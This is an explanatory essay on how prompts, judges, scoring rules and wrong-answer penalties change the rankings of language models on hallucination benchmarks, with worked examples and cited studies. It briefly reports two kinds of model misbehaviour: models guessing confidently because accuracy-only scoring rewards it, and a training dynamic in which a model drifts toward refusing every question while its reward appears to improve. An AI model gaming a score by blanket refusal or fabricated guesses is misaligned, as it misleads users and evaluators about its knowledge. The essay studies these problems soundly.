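The main effect of a choice is the shift in score that all the models share. The interaction is any further shift in one model's score. Subtracting A's score from B's removes the overall level and the main effect, which are the same for both, and leaves the difference between the models plus the difference between their interactions. A choice can therefore reverse the order only if it affects the two models unequally, and by more than the original gap. A choice that multiplied both rates by the same factor would also preserve the order.

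In the grid of eight configurations, A starts with a six-point lead. The second prompt reduces the lead by three points, the second judge by four and the lenient rule by one. No single change erases the lead, but changing both the prompt and the judge puts A one point behind. Because the three effects add up here, a starting lead of more than eight points would have survived in all eight configurations.

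On a hallucination benchmark, the prompt and the model could plausibly interact. An instruction that encourages admitting ignorance can help a lot if the model usually guesses, but little if it already abstains when unsure.

Studies often report how much a choice changes scores, which doesn't show whether it changes rankings. Simson and colleagues scored each of their insurance programs in 28 ways without changing the program. The score measured how unequally a program's errors fell on different racial groups, from 0 for perfectly fair to 1 for completely unfair. For 94.5% of the programs, the highest and lowest scores were at least 0.9 apart, so any single score is close to meaningless unless the reader knows how the evaluator calculated it. But this spread doesn't show whether the programs' order changed, because the order would have stayed the same if each way of scoring had moved all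 the programs by the same amount.

*The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, by Crainic, Yee and Koh, provides more direct evidence about the direction of a difference. They used language models as stand-ins for survey respondents and varied the model, the wording and the temperature, among other things. The framing of the question explained 16% of the variance in answers about gun control, compared with 6.5% for the choice of model. Even so, the gap between simulated supporters of the two American parties kept its direction in 95% of specifications on two survey questions and in 83% on the third, which means reversal shares of roughly 5% and 17%. However, the simulated gap was too large on the well-posed questions, at about 1.7 to 2.2 times the gap among real respondents.

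### Objections to the method

The options in the grid are not a random sample of what evaluators do, so a reversal share of 0.25 does not mean that the next evaluator has a 25% chance of ranking B first. The share changes with the options included, even when the models stay the same. If the evaluator in the example adds a third prompt that works just like the first, two of the twelve configurations favour B and the share falls to 0.17. If the third prompt works like the second instead, four of the twelve favour B and the share rises to 0.33. Short and colleagues therefore describe the results of a multiverse analysis as a set of possibilities and warn against treating the most frequent result as the most likely to be correct.

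The rule against duplicates helps, but it is harder to apply to language models than to regressions. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) notes that even subtle changes in formatting or wording can change a model's behaviour, so two prompts that look redundant may not be. To get something closer to a probability, an evaluator could weight each configuration by how often published evaluations use it, but this would require a survey of practice. Without one, the reversal share can only describe the stated grid. It is still useful, because a share of zero means that none of the listed choices, alone or combined, changes the verdict.

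Del Giudice and Gangestad worry more about what analysts put into the grid. They argue that if some of the options answer different questions, the spread of results will exaggerate the uncertainty about each question. Suppose the evaluator in the example also varies whether abstentions count as failures, which doubles the grid to 16 configurations. If A abstains so often that B does better in all eight of the new ones, B now leads by ten configurations to six, and the reversal share is 0.375. The combined grid looks less stable than either half, because the original eight have a reversal share of 0.25 when analysed separately and the new eight have one of zero.

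Some of the spread that Simson and colleagues found is probably of this kind. Some of their 28 ways of scoring used only people in Los Angeles or San Francisco. Some compared white people with everyone else, while others took the largest difference between any two of nine racial groups, the smallest of which made up about 0.01% of the data. Simson and colleagues strongly discourage one of the options, leaving small groups out of the evaluation. They wanted to show how far a dishonest developer could push a fairness score, and the grid suits that purpose, but it is less useful for judging how uncertain an honest evaluator should be about any one definition of fairness.

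Running a separate multiverse analysis for each question avoids the problem, provided that analysts can agree on the boundaries between questions. Short and colleagues report that some researchers think of equivalence as a matter of degree, while others doubt that two procedures that process the data differently can ever be strictly equivalent. If evaluators split the grid too finely, each part will contain a single configuration, with nothing to compare it to.

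The reversal share also does not reflect the size of the gap. A configuration in which B leads by a tenth of a point counts as much as one in which it leads by ten points. A simple fix is to require a minimum lead. With a minimum of two points, five of the eight configurations in the example favour A, one favours B, and two are too close to call. Other evaluators could choose a different minimum, so it is better to publish all the gaps as well, as a specification curve does. The curve also shows when A wins in every configuration but its lead shrinks from six points to almost nothing.

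### Fixing the grid in advance

An evaluator can bias the results by choosing which configurations to include in the grid. One who knows that the second prompt favours B can add three more prompts like it, or leave it out as unsuitable. The resulting report would look more thorough than a single comparison but could be just as selective. Simonsohn and colleagues argue that it is harder to select whole families of analyses unnoticed than to select one analysis. But this safeguard is weaker when an evaluator can run thousands of configurations before committing to a grid.

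Vaccaro shows how much an evaluator's choices can change the results of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of people's numerical estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. To test whether language models do the same, she combined nine models, three system prompts (general instructions that precede the question), three distances between the number and a sensible answer, three ways of presenting the number, five questions and two rules for outliers, making 2,430 configurations. For each, she calculated an index that is zero if the number has no effect and typically between 0.3 and 0.6 for people. The results ranged from below zero, where estimates moved away from the number, to above 1. A researcher could have selected configurations to report human-like anchoring, no anchoring or reverse anchoring. The researcher could even have selected three models from different companies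 that all showed the effect and presented them as a robustness check.

The range does not measure uncertainty about one quantity, because the nine models may really differ in how susceptible they are, as may the five questions, and a number far from the sensible answer may really have a different effect from a near one. Fixing the model, question, distance and way of presenting the number leaves six configurations, from three system prompts and two outlier rules. Even the system prompts may not be interchangeable, since one asks the model to act like a human and another offers it an incentive. Vaccaro presents the experiment as an illustration and draws no conclusion about whether language models are prone to anchoring. The experiment does show how many different findings a researcher could get from one grid by reporting only part of it.

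Researchers who preregister a study publicly record their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before they collect data. They usually preregister one analysis. This stops them from choosing it after seeing the results, but it doesn't reveal whether another reasonable analysis would have given a different answer. Simonsohn and colleagues therefore suggest registering the whole set of reasonable analyses, as does Vaccaro. She would have researchers list every model, prompt and range of settings, together with the rule for combining the results, such as a specification curve, a pooled estimate or the worst case. They would then report every result, including those that contradict the hypothesis.

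For a hallucination benchmark, this would mean recording the exact version of each model, the full text of the prompts, the judge and its instructions, and how refusals and failed requests are handled. The evaluator would also have to say which choices are arbitrary and how large a lead must be to count. Vaccaro allows some of this to depend on early results if the researcher writes down the rule beforehand, for example that the test will switch to harder questions if the models get more than 90% right.

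According to Vaccaro, the economist John Horton and colleagues accept preregistration for traditional experiments, which have high fixed costs, but see little benefit in it when an experiment on a language model costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. She replies that the low cost makes an undisclosed search so easy. She points to reviews of existing medical research, where reanalysis is also nearly free and registration has become widely accepted. Another objection is that machine learning researchers already publish their code, so anybody can cheaply rerun and check an experiment. Vaccaro answers that the code for the final run doesn't show the prompts the researcher tried and dropped.

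A harder problem is that a researcher can explore first and register afterwards. In Vaccaro's template, researchers state how many prompts and models they tried during development, but a dishonest researcher can lie. She argues that a public record at least makes lying riskier. She also thinks ordinary benchmarks are less exposed to this problem than experiments like hers because their questions and metrics are fixed. This is only partly true of hallucination benchmarks, since the evaluator can still change the prompt or the judge even though the questions may be fixed.

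Even an honest evaluator may register a narrow grid because they overlooked some defensible options. *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses to Explore the Impact of Different Data-Processing and Analysis* (2025) proposes getting the options from a crowd of researchers, so that the grid does not depend on one team's preferences. For a benchmark, the crowd could include the developers of the competing models, who have good reason to notice when a prompt or a judge disadvantages their own model.

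## How answers are counted

The scoring rule is the easiest choice to vary, because doing so only requires recounting stored answers, which readers can often do themselves. If a benchmark publishes two suitable numbers for each model, readers can use simple arithmetic to check whether a different rule would change the ranking.

### Four measures

Let *c* be the share of questions that a model answers correctly, *i* the share it gets wrong, and *a* the share on which it abstains. Some benchmarks also have a share *m* of partly correct answers. These shares add up to 1. Most published results use one of the following measures.

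| Measure | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | *c* | How often does the model give the right answer? |
| Wrong-answer share | *i* | How often does somebody who asks a question get a false answer? |
| Conditional hallucination rate | *i* / (1 − *c*) | When the model doesn't give the right answer, how often does it give a false one? |
| Penalised score | *c* − *p*·*i* | How useful is the model if a wrong answer does *p* times as much harm as a right answer does good? |

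These measures can rank the same two models differently. In the imaginary example from the first section, model A gave 30 right and 20 wrong answers on 100 questions, and model B gave 60 right and 30 wrong. B has the higher accuracy, but A has the lower conditional rate, at 20/70 (29%) against 30/40 (75%). With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, B scores higher, with 30 points to A's 10. With a penalty of 4, A scores higher, with −50 points to B's −60.

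### Why accuracy rewards guessing

When accuracy is the only measure, a right answer earns a point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A guess therefore can't lower the score and may raise it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that abstaining is never the best response under such a rule, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. In their example, a model that abstains when it is uncertain and never hallucinates scores lower than an otherwise identical model that always guesses.

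Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that this helps explain why models still hallucinate. Developers compare versions of a model on popular benchmarks, so they tend to keep the versions that guess. In one example from the paper, DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, none of them in the right season. Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from well-known leaderboards, and nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, rates answers from 1 to 10, and under its instructions an admission of ignorance may score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

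In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA. The older model, o4-mini, answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly but only 20.8% incorrectly, because it declined to answer most of the time. Accuracy alone ranks o4-mini first, but when both models were instructed to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini was more accurate, at 21.8% to 20.2%. So o4-mini's original lead seems to have come from guessing more often rather than from greater knowledge.

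Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations on four leading models. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. On SimpleQA, this lowered the accuracy of all four models, with GPT-5's falling from 49% to 42%. When each wrong answer carried a penalty of 1, the same change raised all four scores, with GPT-5's rising from 0.05 to 0.28. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the change. The experiment doesn't show how much of the hallucination in current models is due to such decisions. Finding that out would require information about how companies select their models.

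Wei and colleagues had already looked for a single number that would discourage guessing on SimpleQA. They reported an F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempted questions that the model gets right. It equals 2*c*/(1 + *c* + *i*), where *c* and *i* are the shares of all questions answered correctly and incorrectly. They acknowledge, crediting Kalai, that a model can always expect to gain from a guess that is more than 50% likely to be right. Their formula implies a lower threshold, equal to half the model's current F-score. GPT-4o, with an F-score of 38.4%, could have expected to gain from any guess with more than about a 19% chance of being right.

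### Choosing a penalty

Penalizing wrong answers removes the incentive to guess blindly. If a wrong answer loses *p* points and a model has a probability *q* of being right, its expected score from answering is *q* − *p*(1 − *q*), compared with zero for abstaining. Answering raises the expected score only if *q* is greater than *p*/(1 + *p*). The model therefore needs to be more than 50% sure when the penalty is 1, 75% when it is 3, and 90% when it is 9. The penalty for a desired confidence threshold *t* is *t*/(1 − *t*).

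Nobody can say which penalty for a wrong answer is right in general. Kalai and colleagues note that an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than an invented weight limit for a lift. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models only rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, which is compatible with any positive penalty. Wei and colleagues describe the threshold that a user would have to set as "somewhat arbitrary". The same problem affects training. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that a model trained with a fixed penalty learns only one trade-off between answering often and answering correctly.

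Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for wrong answers in each question. A model that adjusts its caution to the penalty could then be the best at every penalty. Without a stated penalty, they argue, no model can be best for everyone unless it is always right, because the same behaviour has to serve both cautious and adventurous users.

This works only if models respond to the stated penalty, and the evidence is mixed. In the 2026 experiments, all four models abstained more as the penalty rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9 they scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that abstention stayed low as the penalty increased, and that explicitly telling models to consider their own uncertainty made a negligible difference. Kalai and colleagues also concede that real users rarely state how sure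 they want a model to be, so a test without a stated penalty is closer to ordinary use.

An evaluator can avoid choosing a penalty by calculating where the ranking changes. Two models A and B have the same penalised score when *c*<sub>A</sub> − *p*·*i*<sub>A</sub> = *c*<sub>B</sub> − *p*·*i*<sub>B</sub>, and solving for *p* gives the tie point:

*p* = (*c*<sub>A</sub> − *c*<sub>B</sub>) / (*i*<sub>A</sub> − *i*<sub>B</sub>)

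If model A has both more right answers and more wrong ones than model B, A leads until the penalty for a wrong answer reaches the tie point, and B leads at any higher penalty. For o4-mini (A) and GPT-5-mini (B), the tie point is 4.6/56, or about 0.08 of the credit for a right answer. To prefer o4-mini, a user would have to think that twelve wrong answers do less harm than one right answer does good.

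### AA-Omniscience at its launch

Jackson and colleagues published enough figures to do this calculation for AA-Omniscience. Their main measure, the Omniscience Index, is the penalised score with a penalty of 1, multiplied by 100. It ranges from −100 to 100, and a model with as many right answers as wrong ones scores 0. Although the prompt encourages models to abstain, only three of the 36 models scored above zero when the benchmark came out in November 2025. Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, with 4.8, followed by GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.

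Jackson and colleagues call the conditional rate the "hallucination rate". Kalai and colleagues use the same term for the wrong-answer share, so two publications can report very different hallucination rates for the same answers. The wrong-answer share equals the conditional rate multiplied by the share of questions that the model did not answer correctly. GPT-5 on its "high" reasoning setting had an accuracy of 39% and a conditional rate of 81%, so its wrong-answer share was 0.81 × 0.61, or about 49%. For Claude 4.1 Opus, subtracting the index from the accuracy is more precise and gives 36 − 4.8, or about 31%.

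| Model | Accuracy | Conditional rate | Wrong-answer share | Score at *p* = 0.5 | Score at *p* = 1 | Score at *p* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 19 | 0 | −78 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 14 | −10 | −109 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 20 | 5 | −58 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 5 | −6 | −50 |

The scores in the last four columns are calculated from rounded figures, so they may be off by about a point, or by two or three at the highest penalty.

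GPT-5 and Opus tie at a penalty of about 3/18.2, or 0.16. Rounding could put the true value between about 0.11 and 0.22, but either way GPT-5 comes out ahead only for users who hardly mind wrong answers. Opus and Haiku tie at about 20/9.4, or 2.1. This number is less certain because Jackson and colleagues, in their article announcing the benchmark, give Haiku's conditional rate as both 28% and 26%. With 28%, the tie point would be about 2.6. Grok 4 and Opus tie at about 0.4. Among these four models, Grok 4 leads if the penalty is below 0.4, Opus leads from there to a little over 2, and Haiku leads above that. Opus therefore leads at the official penalty of 1.

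Haiku outscores Opus only at high penalties, where both models score below zero. Opus's score falls below zero at a penalty of about 1.15, and Haiku's at about 0.7. Anyone who minds wrong answers enough to prefer Haiku to Opus would therefore be better off asking neither. This applies to questions as hard as these, which Jackson and colleagues selected for difficulty. On easier questions, both models would stay above zero at higher penalties.

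Haiku also had the lowest conditional rate of all the models, but this does not make its answers the most trustworthy. Of the answers that were either right or wrong, about 58% of Haiku's were wrong, compared with 56% for GPT-5, 50% for Grok 4 and 46% for Opus. Haiku often declined when it couldn't answer correctly, but it could answer far fewer questions correctly, so its wrong answers still outnumbered its right ones.

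### The leaders in December 2026

The best scores have since risen a great deal. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2, on its highest setting, first in both net score (the new name for the index), with 67, and accuracy, with 79%. The questions changed in October 2026, so these figures are not directly comparable with those from the launch. Fable 5.2's net score and accuracy imply that it got about 12% of the questions wrong. It did not answer 21% correctly, so its conditional rate is about 12/21, or 57%. Because the published figures are rounded, the rate could be from about 51% to 63%.

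So the model with the best net score seems to have a higher conditional rate than Claude 4.1 Opus had a year earlier, even though it gets far fewer questions wrong. This is because the denominator includes only the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, and it shrinks as the model gets more right. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong and abstains on 30. Its conditional rate is 20/50, or 40%. If its next version correctly answers 25 of the 30 questions it had abstained on, the rate doubles to 20/25, or 80%, even though it still gets only 20 wrong. An earlier model, Claude Fable 5, showed the same pattern. According to *Behold Mythos!*, it came first on the index and on accuracy but 15th on the measure based on the conditional rate.

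In December, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest conditional rates, at 4% each, followed by LFM3-1.7B at 8%. LFM3-1.7B is a tiny model, with 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Jackson and colleagues found that larger models generally know more, so LFM3-1.7B probably knows few of the answers and declines most questions. The conditional rate doesn't distinguish a model that recognises the gaps in its knowledge from one that declines nearly everything.

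Artificial Analysis's summary names only the leaders on each measure and gives no accuracy for these three models, so their wrong-answer shares can't be calculated. But a wrong-answer share can never be higher than the conditional rate, so all three must give fewer wrong answers than Fable 5.2. They also give fewer right ones. Each therefore ties with Fable 5.2 at some penalty, which must be above 1 because Fable 5.2 leads at 1. If one of the Gemini models had an accuracy of 50%, it would get about 2% of the questions wrong and tie with Fable 5.2 at a penalty of 29/10, or 2.9. With an accuracy of 30%, it would tie at about 5.3.

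The most suitable ranking depends on how the answers will be used. Accuracy suits a person who can easily check an answer and mainly wants to be pointed to it. The wrong-answer share is more relevant to someone who will pass answers on unchecked. The conditional rate matters when the model can search for information, since it should search when it lacks the answer. For this use, Jackson and colleagues suggest models like Haiku that have less knowledge but abstain more readily.

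### Silence and refusals

A model that abstained from every question would have a wrong-answer share and a conditional rate of zero. It would also score 0 on the Omniscience Index, which would have placed it fourth out of 36 at launch. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but point out that no real model behaved this way. The most cautious one attempted 42% of the questions, and the next most cautious 65%. They suggest that a later version could reduce the penalty to 0.5, which would leave the abstaining model at 0 but raise the score of every model that answers. At that penalty, all four models in the table above would score above 0.

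A model that refuses every question may arise in practice if developers train on penalised scores. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that a model can drift towards refusing everything when answering loses points on average. Meanwhile, its training score rises towards zero, which looks like steady improvement. The paper also finds that when the model attempts few answers, a common step in the training algorithm can turn any intended penalty into a penalty of 1. The model then learns to answer once it is 50% confident, even if the developer wanted 90%.

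Models sometimes refuse questions for safety reasons, whether or not they know the answer. Claude Fable 5 had safeguards that blocked certain requests, for example in biology and cybersecurity. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that a blocked request produced no answer, and that evaluators could either score it as a failure or send the question to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The first option measures Fable 5 alone, while the second is closer to what a customer would experience. A third option would be to count the refusal as an abstention, but on a hallucination benchmark this would give the model undeserved credit for caution about facts, since it had refused for safety reasons. The December entry for Fable 5.2 is labeled "Default Fallback", which suggests that Artificial Analysis used another model's answers for at least some blocked questions.

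Evaluators can also disagree about whether a correct answer deserves credit. Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, compared three products that answer questions from a customer's documents, one of them made by their own company, CustomGPT.ai. For 18 of the 1,000 questions, the documents did not contain the answer and the products were supposed to decline. Any answer to these questions received the full penalty of 4, even if it was true. This rule is reasonable for a test of faithfulness to the documents, but not for a test of factual recall. Google's product had the highest accuracy (96.8%), but OpenAI's had the best penalised score at every penalty from 1 to 9.

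The rule about the 18 questions is part of the reason. Google's product answered nearly all of them, and more than half of its answers were true. If Do Rosario and colleagues had counted true answers to these questions as correct, Google's product would have led at any penalty below about 2, based on their rounded figures. The scoring of these questions, which make up less than 2% of the test, therefore determines which product leads at a penalty of 1.

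### Partly correct answers

Jackson and colleagues give partly correct answers no points and no penalty, so the index treats them the same as abstentions. They also include these answers in the denominator of the conditional rate, which makes a model look better than if the answers were counted as wrong. Other evaluators might give them half a point or treat them as wrong. If 5% of a model's answers are partly correct, its index score is ten points higher when they count as right than when they count as wrong. Ten points is more than twice the score that put Claude 4.1 Opus in first place. The order of the models changes only if some have more partly correct answers than others.

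Partly correct answers are also hard to define. Under the instructions for the AA-Omniscience judge, "100.2 million" is correct when the reference answer is "100 million", but "28.1 million" is only partly correct when the reference answer is 28, because it gives more detail than required. If the reference answer is version "1.5.0" of a piece of software, "1.5" is wrong.

SimpleQA's judge has to label each answer as right, wrong or not attempted. Under the instructions of Wei and colleagues, "Malia" is a wrong answer to a question asking for the names of Barack Obama's children. An answer that gives Malia as one of them but expresses uncertainty about the other counts as not attempted. If a paper has 120,000 citations, "100k" is wrong, while "around 100k" counts as not attempted. Two models with the same knowledge can therefore have different shares of wrong answers because one adds "around"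 more often.

### Long answers

A short answer contains one claim, but a biography or summary may contain dozens, so the evaluator must also choose whether to count responses or claims. Counting per response means treating the whole answer as hallucinated if it contains any falsehood. Counting per claim means splitting the answer into separate statements and reporting the share that are false. Kalai and colleagues count per response for simplicity, but say it would be natural to consider degrees of hallucination for open-ended requests.

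The share of responses that contain a falsehood depends heavily on their length. If each claim has a 2% chance of being false, independently of the others, an answer with five claims has about a 10% chance of containing a falsehood, and one with 50 claims has a 64% chance. Counting per response therefore favours models that write little. Counting per claim removes this advantage, but a model can then lower its rate by adding obvious statements that are almost certainly true. Counting per claim also requires a rule for what a single claim is, since "She was born in Vienna in 1912" could be one claim or two.

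The two measures can also rank models differently when the models' answers are equally long. Suppose two models each write 100 biographies of 20 claims each. Model A makes one false claim in each of 40 biographies, and model B makes four in each of 15. The hallucination rate per response is 40% for A and 15% for B, but the rate per claim is 2% for A and 3% for B. Somebody who discards any document containing an error should prefer B, while somebody who corrects each error will have less work with A.

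Vectara's leaderboard counts by response, because its classifier gives each summary a single verdict. Artificial Analysis does something similar in a test of legal work, giving a document no credit if it contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion. This rule allows for minor errors, but someone has to decide which errors are material. Results on short questions may also be a poor guide to long answers. Wei and colleagues leave open whether models that do well on SimpleQA also write more accurate long texts.

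### Comparisons that hold under every penalty

For short answers, at least, some comparisons don't depend on the penalty. A's lead over B in the penalised score is (*c*<sub>A</sub> − *c*<sub>B</sub>) − *p*(*i*<sub>A</sub> − *i*<sub>B</sub>). If A has more right answers and fewer wrong ones, the first bracket is positive and the second is negative, so A leads whatever the penalty. If one model has more right answers and also more wrong ones, the two tie at one value of *p*, and that model leads only when the penalty is lower.

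Among the four launch models in the table, only one of the six pairs passes this test, Grok 4 and GPT-5 (high). Grok 4 had far fewer wrong answers, and Jackson and colleagues list it as slightly ahead on accuracy, although both round to 39%. The SimpleQA results from Kalai and colleagues, who gave the models no instruction about guessing, are clearer. Gemini 3 Pro got 71% right and about 28% wrong. GPT-5 got 49% right and 44% wrong, Grok 4 got 49% and 47%, and Claude Opus 4.5 got 37% and 30%. Gemini 3 Pro therefore beats the other three at every penalty. GPT-5 scores higher than Claude Opus 4.5 until the penalty reaches about 0.9, and lower after that. The models ran on their default settings, and Kalai and colleagues did not intend a controlled comparison between companies.

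A new version of a model often isn't clearly better than its predecessor. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score (right answers minus wrong ones) is slightly lower, by less than the margin of error. The two versions would therefore probably tie if a wrong answer lost about as many points as a right answer earned, so whether Mythos 5.1 is an improvement depends almost entirely on how much a user minds wrong answers.

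An evaluator who publishes only the conditional rate can rank one model above another that scores better under every penalty for wrong answers. Out of 100 questions, a model with 80 right answers and 12 wrong ones scores better at any penalty than a model with 50 right and 15 wrong. Yet its conditional rate is worse, at 60% compared with 30%. The first model also does better on accuracy, the wrong-answer share and the F-score.

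Passing the test rules out the penalty as a source of disagreement, but the evaluator's other choices can still affect the result. Grok 4 gave fewer wrong answers than GPT-5 on AA-Omniscience but slightly more on SimpleQA, where their accuracy was about the same. The two benchmarks used different questions and prompts, and GPT-5 ran with different settings, so the scoring rule can't explain why the order changed.

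## Who or what judges the answers

Every scoring rule depends on the judge's labels, and judges make mistakes. These mistakes, like the evaluator's choices, can change a ranking only if they affect some models more than others.

### Four kinds of judge

For example, an article might report that a fire closed a bridge in Porto for two days, and a model's summary might say that the fire closed the bridge, in Portugal's second-largest city, for three days. "Three days" contradicts the article. Porto is Portugal's second-largest city, but the article doesn't mention this.

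Human annotators compare the two texts and mark any passage that the article doesn't support. FaithBench's annotators would label "three days" as "unwanted", their term for contradictory or unsupported information. They would label the remark about the city as "benign", because general knowledge supports it even though the article doesn't. They use "questionable" for unclear cases.

A trained classifier is a model built only to judge answers. Vectara's classifier, HHEM (Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model), has an open version with 110 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. HHEM gives each summary a single score, without showing which words are at fault.

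A prompted language model is a general-purpose model, such as GPT-4o, that receives the article, the summary and grading instructions. Depending on the instructions, it gives one verdict on the whole summary or a verdict on each claim. Unless the instructions cover background knowledge, the model could accept or reject the remark about the city.

A panel combines several judges, for example by flagging a summary when at least two of three judges flag it. The FACTS Grounding leaderboard, which tests faithfulness to documents, uses judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to reduce the effect of any one model's bias towards its own answers.

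### How judge errors affect a comparison

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. Its sensitivity is the share of hallucinated summaries that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of clean summaries that it flags by mistake. Together with the true hallucination rate, they determine the result that the evaluator sees:

flagged share = sensitivity × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

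Suppose model A hallucinates in 10% of its summaries and model B in 14%. For both models, the judge correctly flags 70% of the summaries with hallucinations and wrongly flags 5% of those without. It therefore flags 0.70 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 11.5% of A's summaries and 14.1% of B's. If it instead wrongly flags 10% of A's hallucination-free summaries, it flags 16.0% of A's summaries in total, and A appears worse than B.

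| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 10% | 14% |
| Flagged, with 5% false alarms on both models | 11.5% | 14.1% |
| Flagged, with 10% false alarms on A and 5% on B | 16.0% | 14.1% |

When the judge's error rates are the same for both models, the gap between the flagged shares equals the true gap multiplied by the difference between the judge's sensitivity and its false-alarm rate. Here it is 4 × 0.65 = 2.6 points. The models are still ranked correctly as long as the judge does better than chance, but the smaller gap is harder to distinguish from random variation.

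A small increase in false alarms could reverse the order. The two models would look equal if the judge's false-alarm rate on A's summaries were just under 8%, or if its sensitivity on B's summaries fell from 70% to about 51%. False alarms matter more because about nine tenths of the summaries are clean, and any of those can be wrongly flagged. They matter even more for better models. If a model hallucinates in 2% of its summaries, this judge flags 6.3% of the summaries, and more than three quarters of those flags are false alarms.

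### Correcting for the errors

An evaluator who knows both error rates can solve the equation for the true rate:

true rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

The judge at first flagged 11.5% of A's summaries, so the formula gives (11.5 − 5)/(70 − 5), or 10%. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language-model judges, together with a confidence interval.

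The error rates have to come from a calibration set, a sample that both humans and the judge have labelled. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula's statistical properties assuming that this sample is independent of the outputs under test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that the judge must also flag hallucinated outputs more often than clean ones. If the judge is only slightly better than chance, the denominator is close to zero and the corrected rate becomes unstable, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026).

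Calibration sets are often too small for a precise correction. Suppose annotators label 200 of A's summaries and find 20 that contain hallucinations. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of the other 180, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 8%. The corrected rate for A would then be between 6% and 14%. That range doesn't include the uncertainty about the judge's sensitivity, which is estimated from only 20 summaries.

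The correction can also fail completely. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that screened conversations in which AI agents handled transactions. In one batch the judge flagged nothing, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The correction can't help there, because the formula never gives a rate above zero when the flagged share is zero. The paper also warns against mixing units. Its estimate of the judge's sensitivity, about 0.2, counted patterns of defects, while the formula needed the share of individual conversational turns. Similarly, an evaluator can't use a sensitivity measured per claim to correct a hallucination rate counted per summary.

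The biggest problem for comparisons between models is that evaluators may reuse one calibration set for every model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that this assumes the judge's error rates are the same for all of them. Applying the same two error rates to every model can change all the corrected rates but never their order. In the example where A has more false alarms, correcting with the shared false-alarm rate of 5% would turn A's 16.0% into 16.9%, still worse than B's 14%. To get A's true hallucination rate of 10%, the evaluator has to use A's own false-alarm rate, which is also 10%.

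*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also considers PPI++, a method that starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them. Suppose annotators find hallucinations in 11% of a sample of A's summaries, while the judge flags 17% of that sample and 16% of all A's summaries. The sample therefore seems slightly worse than A's summaries as a whole, so the method lowers the estimate from 11% towards 10%, by an amount that depends on how much weight it gives the judge. If the evaluator does this separately for each model, it doesn't matter whether the judge is stricter with one of them. However, people have to label a sample from every model on the leaderboard.

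### HHEM and FaithJudge against human annotators

FaithBench, which has human labels for ten models' summaries of each of 75 articles (750 in total), shows how large these errors can be in practice. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, by Tamber, Bao and colleagues, many of them at Vectara, uses these labels to test HHEM and other judges. It also introduces FaithJudge, a language model whose prompt includes other summaries of the same article with their human annotations. For a FaithBench summary, the prompt includes the other nine.

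Tamber and colleagues measure each judge by its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of hallucinated summaries it flags and the share of clean summaries it passes. Random guessing scores 50%, and so does flagging every summary. For this test they left out summaries that annotators labelled benign or questionable. The second column of figures is an average over FaithBench and three older datasets.

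| Judge | FaithBench | Average of four datasets |
|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1, whole summary | 52.6% | 65.8% |
| HHEM-2.1, claim by claim | 66.7% | 67.1% |
| GPT-4o, whole summary | 65.9% | 76.6% |
| o3-mini-high, whole summary | 68.8% | 75.0% |
| o3-mini-high as FaithJudge | 84.0% | not tested |

HHEM scored 52.6% on whole summaries from FaithBench, hardly better than chance. This is partly because FaithBench selected its articles based on disagreements among detectors that included HHEM. HHEM did better on the other datasets, so 52.6% probably understates how well it does on ordinary articles. Splitting each summary into claims before running HHEM raised its score by 14 points. With different instructions for judging whole summaries, o3-mini-high scored 63.3% instead of 68.8%.

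These judges are old, and newer language models would probably do better. But the scores also depend on the human labels, which contain some errors, as Tamber and colleagues observe.

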